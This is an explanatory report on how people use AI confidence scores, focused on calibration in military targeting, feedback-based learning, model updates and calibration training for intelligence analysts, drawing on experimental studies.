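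A count of correct answers also treats all mistakes as equally bad. An operator who correctly thinks a truck is civilian may change their mind when the system labels it "military truck". An armed force might accept missing some military trucks to halve the number of such mistakes. But a warned operator may also distrust a correct label of "civilian truck", and that distrust could get civilians killed. A warning therefore needs to specify which labels it applies to.

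### High confidence on wrong answers

*Too Sure for Our Own Good* (Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger effect. In the study, 184 people answered 20 logic puzzles, each with five possible answers. After answering each puzzle, they saw a scripted AI's answer with high, medium or low confidence, and could change their own. The AI was right on half the puzzles, while people in a pilot study had solved about 26% without help.

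Seeing the AI's advice raised people's accuracy by 20 percentage points on the eight puzzles where the AI was either right with high confidence or wrong with low confidence. It raised accuracy by 2 percentage points on the seven puzzles where the AI was either right with low confidence or wrong with high confidence. The AI had medium confidence on the other five puzzles.

Calibration is a property of many outputs, so a single answer can't be calibrated or miscalibrated. Fregosi and colleagues nevertheless call the eight matched cases "calibrated" and the seven mismatched ones "miscalibrated". Of every 100 outputs that a calibrated classifier scores at 0.8, 20 are wrong, and under the study's labels those 20 would be miscalibrated. The study's comparison is closer to one of discrimination, which is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. High confidence always meant a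 right answer and low confidence a wrong one in the matched cases (an AUROC of 1), and the reverse was true in the mismatched cases (an AUROC of 0).

The difference between 20 points and 2 therefore doesn't estimate what an armed force would gain by recalibrating a classifier. With two labels, a wrong answer that had a higher confidence score than a right one would still have a higher score after temperature scaling. The two sets also used different puzzles, and everyone solved them in the same order, so some of the difference may come from the puzzles.

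The study is better evidence of how people respond to a misleading score on a particular case. When participants started with a wrong answer and the AI was right, they accepted its advice more often than not if its confidence score was high, but usually kept their wrong answer if the score was low. When they started with the right answer, a wrong suggestion was more likely to change their minds if it came with a high score than a low one.

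Participants rated the matched advice slightly more useful (2.21 versus 2.09 on a four-point scale). Fregosi and colleagues think people may have sensed which confidence labels were misleading. Such a small difference is weak evidence for this, especially since most of Li's participants failed to recognise miscalibration when asked directly.

### Combining a calibrated score with one's own judgement

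Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2023), in *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making*, argue that even a perfectly calibrated score can be hard to use. People naturally trust a prediction more when its score is higher, but this rule can be wrong for someone who also has their own view of the case.

In the invented example below, a classifier gives each of 200 vehicles a score, which is its estimate of the probability that the vehicle is military. The scores are calibrated because 60 of the 100 vehicles scored 0.6 are military, as are 80 of the 100 scored 0.8.

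| Score | Operator's own impression | Vehicles | Military | Share military |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | Military | 50 | 32 | 64% |
| 0.6 | Civilian | 50 | 28 | 56% |
| 0.8 | Military | 75 | 72 | 96% |
| 0.8 | Civilian | 25 | 8 | 32% |

When the operator thinks a vehicle is civilian, one scored 0.8 for "military" is less likely to be military than one scored 0.6. This could happen if the vehicles scored 0.6 are mostly in blurred images, where the operator's impression is little better than a guess, and those scored 0.8 are in clearer ones. An operator who disagrees with the classifier about a clearer image has probably seen something the classifier does not use, such as a company name on a door. In these cases the operator would be right most often by accepting the "military" label at 0.6 and rejecting it at 0.8, a rule few people would discover from experience.

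Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez propose aligning the scores with the user's own confidence. Among cases about which the user feels equally sure, a higher score should never mean a lower chance that the prediction is true. One way to achieve this is to calibrate the scores separately for each level of the user's confidence. In the example, the operator would first say whether the vehicle looked military. The system would then change the 0.8 to 0.96 if the answer was yes and to 0.32 if it was no. Their experiments on four tasks suggest that such scores may lead to better decisions.

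For a targeting system, this would require many cases in which somebody recorded the operator's impression and later established what the vehicle was. The operator would have to give that impression before seeing the score. In an experiment by Li, Yang and colleagues (*As Confidence Aligns*, 2025), people's confidence in their own answers moved towards the confidence the AI expressed, so an impression recorded after the operator saw the score would partly repeat it.

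A user's confidence in their own judgment may need calibrating too. *Are You Really Sure?* (2024) reports that helping people judge their own accuracy improved their results and made them reject correct advice less often, but did not stop them from accepting wrong advice.

### When exaggerated confidence helped

In *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration*, Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022) reached a conclusion that seems to contradict Li's. They found in several different tasks that presenting an AI as more confident than it should be can make people's final decisions more accurate, according to the summary in *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (Nizri, Azaria and colleagues, 2025).

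Exaggerating an AI's confidence score can help when people give good advice too little weight. Suppose an AI is right in 80% of the cases where it disagrees with a user, but the user accepts its answer in only half of them. If a higher score persuades the user to accept more often, it will correct more mistakes than it causes, provided the extra advice the user accepts is about as good as the rest.

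Li's participants had less to gain from exaggerated confidence. The AI was right on 21 of the 30 photographs. If people's first answers were right on about 65% of those 21, they had only about seven mistakes for the AI to correct, and they already corrected 5.7 with the calibrated AI. The overconfident AI produced no more corrections but led them to give up more right answers. Exaggeration can therefore help one group of users and harm another, and a developer would have to measure how a particular group uses advice to know which to expect.

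Nizri and colleagues changed the displayed score to allow for how people perceive probabilities. Their method uses prospect theory, an account of decisions under risk which holds that people overestimate small probabilities and underestimate large ones. If the screen shows a probability p, its perceived value is

w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)

Here γ measures how strong the distortion is. The researchers used a value of 0.71, taken from earlier work on Americans. With this value, 90% feels like about 79% and 10% like about 17%. To make a true probability of 79% feel like 79%, the system displays 90%.

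In one of the two experiments, 150 online workers saw rain forecasts and rated how likely they would be to cancel an outdoor activity. Ordinary calibration reduced the forecasting model's expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.089 to 0.008, but people's decisions still did not match the forecasts. Adding the correction for perception made decisions follow the forecasts significantly more closely. People reported the same trust in the model with either method.

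Following a forecast more closely does not necessarily lead to a better decision, because the point at which someone should cancel depends on how much they mind getting wet. A distorted score also causes problems when more than one person uses it. An operator might read the displayed 90% as intended, but a commander who estimates errors from a list of such scores would expect 10 errors in 100 when the true number is 21. For targeting, it would be safer to keep the displayed score calibrated and teach people how to read it.

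### Online volunteers and trained operators

Most participants in these experiments were online volunteers with no special knowledge of the task and little at stake. Li and colleagues caution that people may decide more conservatively in high-risk work, including military work. That could reduce the harm from overconfident scores and increase the harm from underconfident ones. The effect sizes, such as 12 points of accuracy against 7, are therefore poor predictions for a targeting cell.

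Trained operators may also have information that the model lacks. The workers in Zhang's study had nearly the same information as the model and were less skilled at using it. An experienced analyst with several sources may gain more from a calibrated score, because the analyst can turn to the other sources when the score is low. An operator who sees only the drone video has less of an advantage, especially when a person in the video is 12 pixels wide.

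Everyone in Zhang's and Li's experiments answered before seeing any advice, and Zhang's workers had to wait ten seconds before submitting that answer. But on many targeting displays, the box and the score appear with the vehicle, so the operator may never form an independent opinion. The experiments probably give people a better chance of resisting wrong advice than such a display would.

Operators are probably most like the volunteers in failing to notice that scores are miscalibrated. Li's group withheld feedback during the 30 test photographs because people at work often don't find out straight away whether they were right. An operator may never learn who was in a truck. Without that information, an operator can't tell any better than a volunteer whether the scores are 10 points too high.

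## Learning a score's errors from feedback

People can learn to correct a biased confidence score within minutes if they find out immediately whether each answer was right. Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, tested this with 200 people recruited online. In each of 50 trials, a participant watched coloured dots move for one second. The screen then showed a model's answer about which colour had the most dots and its confidence to the nearest 10%. The participant judged whether the model was correct, found out immediately, and earned one cent for a right judgement. The colours had equal numbers of dots, so the score was the only useful clue.

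The researchers generated the answers and scores at random. The model was right half the time for everyone, but each participant saw one of four kinds of score:

| Kind of score | Typical score when right | Typical score when wrong | Judgements correct, trials 1–10 | Judgements correct, trials 41–50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 73% | 27% | 62% | 86% |
| Overconfident | 88% | 50% | 55% | 87% |
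| Underconfident | 50% | 12% | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | 27% | 73% | 42% | 69% |

At first, people with the overconfident model accepted 62% of its wrong answers. By the end they accepted 19%, while still recognising 92% of its correct ones.

Reversed scores were much harder to learn. Participants began below chance because they trusted high scores, which in this group usually meant an error. Li and Steyvers counted people as non-learners if they got 60% or less of the last 20 trials right. By this measure, 44% of the reversed group never learned, compared with under 15% in each of the other groups.

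### A straight line in log odds

To explain the learning, Li and Steyvers assume that people translate each score into a believed accuracy. The translation uses log odds, the natural logarithm of the odds. A probability of 50% has log odds of 0, 90% has log odds of about 2.2, and 10% has about −2.2. If c is the displayed score and v is the accuracy the person believes it stands for, then

ln(v / (1 − v)) = b + w × ln(c / (1 − c))

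This is a straight line. Its intercept, b, is the person's general trust in the model, and its slope, w, is the weight the person gives to the score. Someone with b = 0 and w = 1 takes every score at face value.

With two labels, the same line describes two corrections from earlier sections. Temperature scaling changes the slope, so a temperature of 2 gives w = 0.5. The base-rate correction for the mostly civilian road changes the intercept to about −2.9.

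After each trial, the person compares the outcome, g, with the belief. The outcome is 1 if the model was right and 0 if it was wrong:

new b = b + α_b × (g − v)

new w = w + α_w × (g − v) × ln(c / (1 − c))

The learning rates, α_b and α_w, set how much one outcome changes b and w. Suppose a beginner has b = 0.6 and w = 0.7, close to the averages the researchers estimated. A score of 0.9 then gives 0.6 + 0.7 × 2.2 = 2.14, a believed accuracy of 89%. If the model is wrong, g − v is −0.89. With both learning rates at 0.2, b falls to 0.42 and w to 0.31. The next time the beginner sees a score of 0.9, the believed accuracy is 75%. For a score of 0.5, believed accuracy falls only from 65% to 60%.

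An error at 0.5 would have lowered only general trust, because the log odds of 0.5 are zero. Confident errors change the slope most.

In the overconfident group, the average intercept fell from 0.62 to −1.9 and the slope rose to almost 3. These averages imply that people came to expect the model to be right only above a score of about 0.66. The best cut-off was about 0.75, so they had corrected most but not all of the bias. In the reversed group, learners ended with a slope of −2.15, which means they took higher scores as a sign that the model was more likely to be wrong. Non-learners ended with a slope near zero. They had stopped using the score but had not worked out that they should reverse it.

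The formula's predictions matched 75% of individual judgements, which is good evidence that a simple rule can reproduce the learning, though other rules might do so too. Participants only had to answer "correct" or "wrong", so someone who had learned to accept everything from 80% upwards would have done very well. The experiment therefore shows that people can move a threshold, but it is weaker evidence that they can learn to read a displayed 0.9 as a 70% chance.

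Learning may also be less gradual than the formula suggests. *The Belief Update Gate* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) reanalysed 7,200 trials in which 240 people used an AI for grammar, travel planning and questions about pictures. After each trial, participants learned whether the AI had been right and then stated how likely it was to be right in future. In 67% of cases, the stated figure did not change. Biswas and colleagues point out that some people may have changed their minds slightly and rounded to the same number. A trainer who asks operators for a trust rating after every image could therefore miss small changes in belief.

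### Learning with and without feedback

In the Singapore experiment on city photographs, most people did not notice that an AI's confidence was too high or too low. They received no feedback. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) provides direct evidence of how much feedback matters.

In their third experiment, 420 students answered questions about science, logic and probability, then received advice from a language model on five of them. The model was right on all of the first four or wrong on all of them. On the fifth, it always argued against an answer that the student had got right and felt very sure of. The researchers randomly chose who learned the correct answer after each question. Some students chatted with the model, and others saw only one line stating its answer, which is closer to a caption on a targeting display.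 The table gives the share who gave up their correct fifth answer:

| Form of advice | Model's record on the first four | With feedback | Without feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation | All right | 67% | 38% |
| Conversation | All wrong | 21% | 48% |
| One line | All right | 25% | 19% |
| One line | All wrong | 6% | 16% |

The model's record made no significant difference to students who got no feedback. Those who got feedback learned to distrust a bad model, but they also became easier to mislead when a good model made a mistake. An operator who has seen a classifier succeed many times could be misled in the same way.

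In *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited*, Lu and Yin (2021) asked people to predict whether speed daters wanted to see their dates again. When people knew nothing about a model's performance, they relied on it more if it had agreed with them on cases where they felt sure. Agreement is a poor guide to accuracy when the person and the model make the same mistake. An operator who mistakes former army lorries for military vehicles would gain confidence in a classifier that does the same. Once Lu and Yin told people the model's overall accuracy on the first set of cases, that figure influenced their reliance most, and past agreement no longer mattered.

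### A few confident errors

Li and Steyvers's models were biased in the same way throughout. In *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty*, Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues (2023) tested the effect of a brief run of bad scores. For each of 60 questions, participants saw a simulated AI's answer and confidence, judged whether the answer was right, bet up to 10 cents on their judgement, and then found out whether they were correct. The questions had invented premises, so nobody could look up the answers.

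One group saw ordinary scores throughout. Another saw ten ordinary questions, then five wrong answers with confidence between 70% and 100%, then 45 ordinary questions. The first group bet 7 cents on average, and 89% of its judgements were correct. The second bet 5 cents on average, and 78% of its judgements were correct. Five correct answers with very low confidence were less harmful. After the five misleading scores, people won about 4.2 cents per question if the scores had been too low and 4.0 if they had been too high, compared with 5.2 in the group with ordinary scores.

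The researchers also varied the number of confident errors:

| Confident errors | Average bet after question 40 | Judgements correct after question 40 | Winnings from question 19 on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.8¢ | 92% | 207¢ |
| 1 | 6.4¢ | 88% | 188¢ |
| 3 | 5.9¢ | 82% | 193¢ |
| 5 | 5.3¢ | 90% | 158¢ |
| 7 | 5.5¢ | 86% | 147¢ |
| 9 | 5.8¢ | 84% | 118¢ |

People who had seen five errors eventually judged the answers almost as well as people who had seen none, but they still bet less. The drop in bets after a single error was not statistically significant.

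Some of this caution was reasonable. By question 15, a participant in the five-error group had typically seen two or three correct answers with confidence between 70% and 85%, and two or three wrong ones, so these scores had been right about half the time. By question 60, the total would have been about 14 correct and two or three wrong, or 85% correct, so participants had good reason to trust high scores again. Someone who learns quickly from errors will correct a steady bias sooner but will also overreact to a short bad run.

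The distrust also spread to questions of another kind. When the confident errors occurred only in mathematics questions or only in trivia questions, people bet less on both kinds, with the larger drop on the kind that had the errors. If operators react similarly, a few confident mistakes about trucks could make them doubt a system's correct labels for buildings.

### What strikes reveal about a score

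Combat rarely provides the quick and certain feedback these participants had. The Pentagon at first called an August 2021 drone strike in Kabul "righteous", then admitted that it had killed ten civilians (The Intercept, 2021). An operator who had relied on a score in such a strike would have counted the strike as a success until the correction.

Aerial assessments can miss people killed by a strike. The Intercept (2020), citing a report by the groups CIVIC and HRI, describes an unpublished US Defense Department study of strikes in Afghanistan. In 90% of the cases analysed, the first aerial assessment missed civilian casualties that ground forces later identified. The study may have concentrated on cases with known casualties, so the figure is not an error rate for all strikes.

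Even a correct assessment may not reach the people who need it. RAND's *Trying to Forestall the Next Civilian Casualty Horror* (2022) describes a damage assessment stored on a classified network that the officials reviewing the incident could not access. The New York Times analysed Pentagon documents and found that the military had dismissed many allegations of civilian casualties after little evaluation.

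Operators who receive inaccurate feedback will learn to correct a score by the wrong amount. Suppose a unit attacks 100 vehicles scored 0.9, of which 70 are military. If the assessors record half of the 30 civilian vehicles as military, the unit counts 85 successes and concludes that a score of 0.9 is nearly right.

Feedback can mislead even when every assessment is accurate, because a unit mostly learns about the targets it attacks. In the earlier example of 100 vehicles scored 0.8, 72 of the 75 that also looked military to the operator were military, compared with eight of the other 25. If the unit attacks only the first group, it will find that 96% of its targets were military and may decide that the system is underconfident. That would give the operator a reason to trust the system over their own judgement the next time they disagree with a score of 0.8, although the system is usually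 wrong in such cases.

Lu and Yin describe the same difficulty in university admissions, where nobody can observe how a rejected applicant would have done. In targeting, a unit can partly remedy this by checking a random sample of the vehicles it did not attack, if other intelligence can establish what they were.

A single operator will also see too few outcomes to learn a score's errors reliably. If an operator learns that 18 of 20 vehicles scored near 0.9 were labeled correctly, the observed rate is 90%, but the 95% Wilson interval, a standard calculation for proportions, runs from about 70% to 97%. If 100 operators each checked 20 labels from a classifier that was right 70% of the time, three or four of them would see at least 18 correct. With 180 correct out of 200, the interval narrows to about 85% to 93%. Those 200 outcomes would cover only one score band, and the operator would need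 more to compare vehicles on open road with vehicles under trees. Units would do better to pool their results than to rely on each operator's experience.

Li and Steyvers's participants could learn from 50 outcomes because the scores they saw separated right answers from wrong ones almost perfectly. An ideal participant could have judged 97% of the answers correctly, and the study's settings imply an AUROC above 0.99. The vision-language models in the earlier puzzle study had an AUROC of 0.65. At that level, even the best cut-off would give about 61% correct judgements, assuming that right and wrong answers were equally common and their scores followed bell curves of equal width. An operator learning from such scores would often see a good rule give a wrong judgement or a bad rule give a correct one.

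Li and Steyvers acknowledge that delayed or missing feedback would make learning harder. Their participants had one short session, so nobody knows how long the correction would last. Practice on recorded images would resemble their experiment much more than combat does, because the trainer knows the correct answers and can reveal them at once.

### After the model or the scene changes

Operators who have learned a system's errors may have to relearn them when the developer updates it. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, studied this with an online game. Workers saw a series of coloured shapes, each with a recommendation from an AI called Marvin on whether the object was defective. Accepting a correct recommendation earned 4 cents, and accepting a wrong one cost 16. Workers could also get the right answer another way, for no gain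 or loss.

Marvin was right 80% of the time at first, so accepting all its answers earned nothing on average (0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 16 = 0). To make money, workers had to learn where it failed, for example on blue squares. Halfway through the 150 rounds, the researchers raised its accuracy to 85%. The update helped when it introduced no new kinds of error. When it did, workers earned less than they would have with the old, less accurate version, because they had to relearn when to trust Marvin.

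Ordinary retraining can cause large changes of this kind. Bansal and colleagues trained classifiers on 200 examples and again on 5,000. In one type of classifier that predicted hospital deaths, the AUROC rose from 0.68 to 0.77, but the new version correctly classified only 40% of the cases the old one had got right. They found that developers can reduce new errors by penalising them during training, often with little loss of accuracy at first.

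An update that improves calibration can also mislead an experienced operator. Suppose the operator has learned to read a displayed 0.90 as 70%. The developer then applies temperature scaling, and the same detection appears as 0.70. If the operator keeps applying the old correction, which multiplies the log odds by about 0.38, they will read the new score as 58% and rely too little on a display that is now accurate.

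Advice that becomes less accurate can do more immediate damage. Chong, Zhang and colleagues (2022) released *Experimental data on trial-by-trial AI assistance, feedback, human confidence and decisions*, which records 100 people solving 30 chess puzzles with AI advice. For one group, the advice fell from 80% to 20% correct after puzzle 20. In *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance*, Liu (2026) calculated that this group chose a good move 70% of the time in the ten puzzles before the change, 21% in the next five and 33% in the last five. Of the 48 people whose earlier results were good enough to compare, about 8% recovered to at least 90% of their earlier level.

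Part of that drop was unavoidable because people lost the good advice they had been receiving. Liu's recovery measure compares their results with those they had achieved with that advice, so it exaggerates how badly they adapted. Even so, their results improved only partly over ten puzzles. The advice's accuracy had also fallen much further than it would after most software updates, so the change should have been easier to notice.

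Telling users about an update may help, but the evidence is indirect. *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025) cites research in which users often kept trusting a system after an update made it worse, and other work in which a simple notice of an update helped repair trust after failures. Restored trust is useful only if the new version is reliable enough to justify it, and an operator also needs to know which errors have changed.

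Studies of unfamiliar data give mixed results. *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations* (Liu, Lai and Tan, 2021) compared how people used predictions on cases that resembled the training data and on cases that did not. When predicting whether defendants would reoffend, people accepted fewer of the model's wrong predictions on unfamiliar cases. When guessing someone's profession from a short biography, they agreed with the model more often on unfamiliar cases. *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation* (2022) reports that Chiang and Yin's participants also relied more on a model on unfamiliar data, where it performed worse.

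Warnings about unfamiliar objects also do not guarantee that people will correct a classifier's errors. In *Investigating the Effects of Classification Model Error Type on Trust-relevant Criteria*, Harris, Capiola and colleagues, a group that included researchers at the US Air Force Research Laboratory, tested a classifier of cats and dogs that marked its errors with a yellow border for low confidence. Some of the 130 participants saw errors on cats and dogs, while others saw errors on animals the model had no label for, such as squirrels. The second group responded faster and felt they better understood how the model worked, but they corrected fewer errors.

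None of these experiments on unfamiliar data first taught people to correct a biased score and then changed the scene. Judging from the arithmetic of base rates, such a correction could do harm. An operator on the mostly civilian road might learn to read 0.90 as 32%. If the unit then moves to an area where half the vehicles are military, 0.90 again means a 90% chance that the vehicle is military, but an operator who still applies the old correction will think it is probably civilian.

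## Calibration courses for intelligence analysts

An operator who doubts a classifier's score has to use their own judgement, and people often misjudge how reliable that is. Calibration training tries to correct this. Trainees answer questions, state how sure they are of each answer, see how often they were right, and adjust. The aim is for their confidence to match their accuracy, as a model's scores should.

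Weather forecasters, experienced bridge players and racetrack bettors are well calibrated, and they find out quickly whether they were right. Intelligence analysts seldom get such quick feedback, so several researchers have tested whether a short course can replace it. Most of these courses do not involve AI, so their value for targeting depends on whether people who are well calibrated about their own judgments also make better use of a machine's confidence score.

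### A commercial course for Canadian analysts

Kelly and Mandel (2024), in *The effect of calibration training on the calibration of intelligence analysts' judgments*, tested a course sold by Hubbard Decision Research on 70 analysts from Canadian government departments. One of the analysts' organisations had already used the course and wanted to know whether it worked.

The course is online and takes three to four hours. Trainees answer 200 general-knowledge questions in six tests. Half are true-or-false statements, for example about which planet is farther from Earth, and trainees rate their confidence in each answer from 50% to 100%. The other half ask for a range that the trainee is 90% sure contains the right figure, such as the year of Shakespeare's birth. After each test, trainees see the correct answers and how their confidence compared with their results. They also learn a routine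 to apply to every judgement:

1. Make a first estimate. For a range, start extremely wide.
2. Choose between two bets. One pays $1,000 if the answer is right. The other pays $1,000 if a wheel lands on a winning section, which for an answer held with 80% confidence covers 80% of the wheel. A trainee who prefers the wheel is less than 80% sure and should lower the figure. One who prefers to bet on the answer should raise it.
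3. Assume the answer is wrong, think of reasons why, and revise it. The course calls this a premortem.
4. Make any correction that the last test's results suggest.

The analysts answered 20 true-or-false questions and gave 20 ranges, all about the populations of large cities, about a week before the course and typically a day after it. Kelly and Mandel measured bias as confidence minus accuracy, so a positive number means overconfidence. They also measured miscalibration, the absolute value of that difference. For the two tasks combined, average miscalibration fell from 0.33 to 0.19 and average bias from 0.21 to 0.01.

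The bias of 0.01 is close to zero because it averages two opposite errors. The paper gives before-and-after bias only for the tasks combined. The figures marked "about" below follow from those averages and the paper's significance tests for each task.

| | Before the course | After the course |
|---|---|---|
| 90% ranges that contained the true population | about 38% | about 74% |
| True-or-false answers that were correct | 80% | 76% |
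| Average confidence in true-or-false answers | about 70% | about 62% |

Before the course, the analysts' ranges were far too narrow. About 8 in 20 contained the true figure, when 18 should have, and the course raised this to about 15. On the true-or-false questions, the analysts' underconfidence grew from about 10 percentage points to about 14. That increase in bias was statistically significant, but the increase in miscalibration was not.

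Deciding whether a vehicle is military, like making an intelligence forecast, is much more like answering a true-or-false question than estimating a population. In earlier research on more than 2,000 forecasts by Canadian intelligence analysts, Mandel and a colleague also found underconfidence. A course that lowers confidence may therefore be correcting overconfidence that these operators and analysts don't have.

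### Lower confidence or better judgement

Kelly and Mandel conclude that the course made analysts less confident in general but no better at sensing when they were right. Suppose an analyst identifies vehicles, half in clear images and half in blurred ones. The analyst is right about 95% of the clear ones and 55% of the blurred ones, or 75% overall, but feels 85% sure every time. After a course, the analyst might say 75% every time. That matches the analyst's overall accuracy, but a reader still can't tell which identifications to check. An analyst whose judgement had improved would say about 95% for the clear images and 55% for the blurred ones.

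Lowering an analyst's confidence generally has the same limits as temperature scaling for a model, and it can make the analyst's estimates wrong when the work changes. If the analyst's next assignment has only clear images, an estimate of 75% is 20 points too low.

Two results support Kelly and Mandel's conclusion. First, confidence fell on both tasks, although better judgement should have raised it where it was too low. Second, analysts who improved more on one task did not improve more on the other (the gains correlated at −0.06 for miscalibration and −0.10 for bias).

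The correlations are weak evidence because 20 questions measure one person's calibration poorly, and the noise could hide a real connection between the gains. The fall in confidence on both tasks is more convincing because it is an average over 70 people.

The study had no control group, so some of the change may have come from taking a similar test twice. It also cannot show whether the effect lasted. Kelly and Mandel suspect that the course's content contributed to the drop in confidence. The course covers overconfidence much more than underconfidence, and the premortem exercise has analysts look only for reasons why an answer might be wrong.

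### An hour's training for forecasters

Forecasting tournaments provide a stronger test of training because the organisers chose at random who received it. *Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) covers four years of tournaments sponsored by the US intelligence community. Volunteers estimated the probability of events such as a Russian missile test before a given date, and could update their estimates until the outcome was known.

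The training took less than an hour. It taught people to start from how often similar events had happened, average independent opinions, use statistical models where they existed, and watch for common biases. It also explained the difference between calibration and resolution, the forecasters' term for discrimination.

The organisers used the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the forecast and the outcome, so lower is better. A 70% forecast scores (0.7 − 1)² + (0.3 − 0)² = 0.18 if the event happens and 0.98 if it doesn't. In the first year, untrained forecasters averaged 0.42 and trained ones 0.38. Across the four years, trained forecasters' scores were 6% to 11% better according to the paper's summary, although its results table gives 12% for the second year. These figures cover only people who forecast on more than 30 questions in a year.

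The first year also included another kind of training, which had people question their assumptions and imagine best and worst cases, much as intelligence agencies already teach. It improved scores by 11%, compared with 10% for the probability training, so the benefit may have come partly from thinking harder about each question. In the fourth year, trained forecasters could mark which of ten principles they had used. Only one, starting from similar past events, was associated with significantly better scores, but forecasters may have used it mostly on questions where it was easy to apply.

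A better Brier score can come from lower confidence, better predictions, or both. Moore, Swift and colleagues (2017), in *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition*, measured the two separately in the first three years of the same project. Among people working alone, average confidence was 64.9% without training and 63.5% with it, and the share of correct predictions was 60.7% and 61.5%, respectively. Overconfidence was therefore 4.3 points without training and 2.0 with it, and lower confidence accounts for roughly two-thirds of the difference.

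The tournament training also worked mainly by making people less sure, but it had two advantages over the commercial course. The forecasters were overconfident to begin with, so lower confidence was the right correction, and their training also warned against excessive caution. Chang and colleagues cite other analyses of the tournaments in which training improved resolution as well as calibration. A uniform drop in confidence would not improve resolution.

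The benefit of training lasted through each forecasting year, which is unusual. Moore and colleagues describe an older study with 45 minutes of instruction and 22 hour-long test sessions, and another with six two-hour sessions. In both, the benefit faded and carried over poorly to other tasks. Experience in the tournaments did not replace training, since forecasters in their third year were no better calibrated than those in their first.

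### Teaching analysts to draw the numbers

Mandel (2015), in *Instruction in information structuring improves Bayesian judgment in intelligence analysts*, taught a narrower skill to 43 trainees at the Canadian Forces School of Military Intelligence. They learned to combine a base rate with a test's error rates by drawing a tree of whole numbers. One version of the tutorial was about medical tests, but at a senior instructor's suggestion, most trainees had a version about identifying insurgents.

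For the mostly civilian road described earlier, the tree would split 1,000 vehicles into military and civilian, then split each group into flagged and unflagged. The analyst would see that 45 of the 83 flagged vehicles are military. People given only percentages often make large errors. On a similar problem about breast cancer screening, 95 of 100 doctors gave estimates roughly ten times the correct answer of about 8%.

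Before and after the tutorial, the trainees solved eight problems about whether a person belonged to group A or group B. In one, 42% of group A and 2% of group B had some attribute, and the person in question had it. The groups were the same size, so the chance that the person belonged to group A was 42/44, or 95%, and the chance for group B was 5%. A common mistake is to answer 42% and 2%, which are the chances that a member of each group has the attribute, and which add up to only 44% instead of 100%.

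The trainees' two figures added up to 91% on average before the tutorial and 99% after it. The share of trainees whose figures added up to 100% on all eight problems rose from 54% to 83%. Each trainee also had to choose a group, and the share who consistently chose the one they had rated more likely rose from 53% to 83%.

Unlike the commercial course, the tutorial changed answers mainly where they were wrong. The average total rose from 83% to 95% on problems where the common mistake makes the total too low, and did not change significantly on the other problems, where it was already close to 100%. This is better evidence of improved reasoning than a shift of all answers in one direction would be.

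Groups A and B were always the same size, so the trainees never had to correct for an uneven base rate, although the tutorial taught them how. The test therefore doesn't show that they would allow for how few vehicles on a road are military when judging a target. The study had no control group. The second test came immediately after the lesson, but Mandel cites experiments by other researchers in which people who had learned with similar diagrams did as well after five weeks, or in one case three months, as they had just after training.

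Mandel cautions that the method has limited use in ordinary intelligence work, where analysts rarely have measured probabilities to put into the tree. The method is better suited to a tested classifier, because the developer can supply the error rates, though the analyst still has to estimate the base rate.

### Learning caution from a model

A model's probabilities can also serve as training material. *Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* (Hegeman, Hasan and colleagues, November 2026) reported an experiment with 300 online volunteers who had no medical training. They looked at images of white blood cells and estimated the probability that each was a blast, an immature cell that can be a sign of cancer.

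The volunteers first judged 100 images and learned the correct answer after each one. They then judged another 100 and saw a model's prediction after each judgement. Finally, they judged new images with no help or feedback. The model was about 94% accurate, and the volunteers knew this. One group saw the model's original probabilities, which were too cautious for such an accurate model. A second group saw recalibrated probabilities, which were below 10% or above 90% for more than 80% of the images. A third group saw only the predicted label.

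| Predictions shown | Calibration error, first stage | Calibration error, last stage | Correct, first stage | Correct, last stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, cautious probabilities | 0.063 | 0.041 | 70% | 74% |
| Recalibrated probabilities | 0.062 | 0.068 | 69% | 72% |
| Label only | 0.067 | 0.067 | 67% | 70% |

Only the group that saw the cautious probabilities reduced its calibration error, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the actual frequency. Its expected calibration error, which doesn't square the gaps, fell from 0.21 to 0.16. At the start, when a typical member of this group said there was a 90% chance that a cell was a blast, the actual chance was about 68%. By the end it was about 76%, so even this group was still overconfident.

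The cautious group did not clearly improve more than the other groups at telling the cells apart. All three groups got a few more cells right in the last stage. The cautious group's resolution rose from 0.058 to 0.068 out of a possible 0.25, but the researchers could not distinguish this gain from the other groups' smaller ones. They also statistically removed any general change in confidence from everyone's answers, and found no sign that the cautious group had learned which cells deserved more doubt. Like the Canadian analysts, these volunteers had mostly become less sure of everything, which helped because they had been much too sure before.

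The experiment measured how well people judged cells on their own, not how well they used the model, so it doesn't justify showing operators scores that are too low. Anyone who took the cautious probabilities literally would have trusted a 94% accurate model too little. Hegeman and colleagues recommend keeping a model's calibrated probability available and disclosing when a display has been altered for teaching. They tested the volunteers in the same session, so nobody knows whether the improvement would last a week.

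### From one's own certainty to the machine's

None of these courses tested how trainees use a machine's confidence scores. Other experiments have examined whether that skill is connected to calibrating one's own judgments, with mixed results.

The most direct test is *Are You Really Sure?*, in which calibrating people's confidence in themselves reduced under-reliance on the AI but not over-reliance. The researchers first compared three exercises without any AI. Considering the opposite answer brought people's confidence closer to their accuracy, as did seeing how their confidence compared with their results. Treating each judgement as a bet had no clear effect, which is a reason to doubt the second step of the commercial course, although the exercises may have differed. Considering the opposite was more tiring, and people liked it less.

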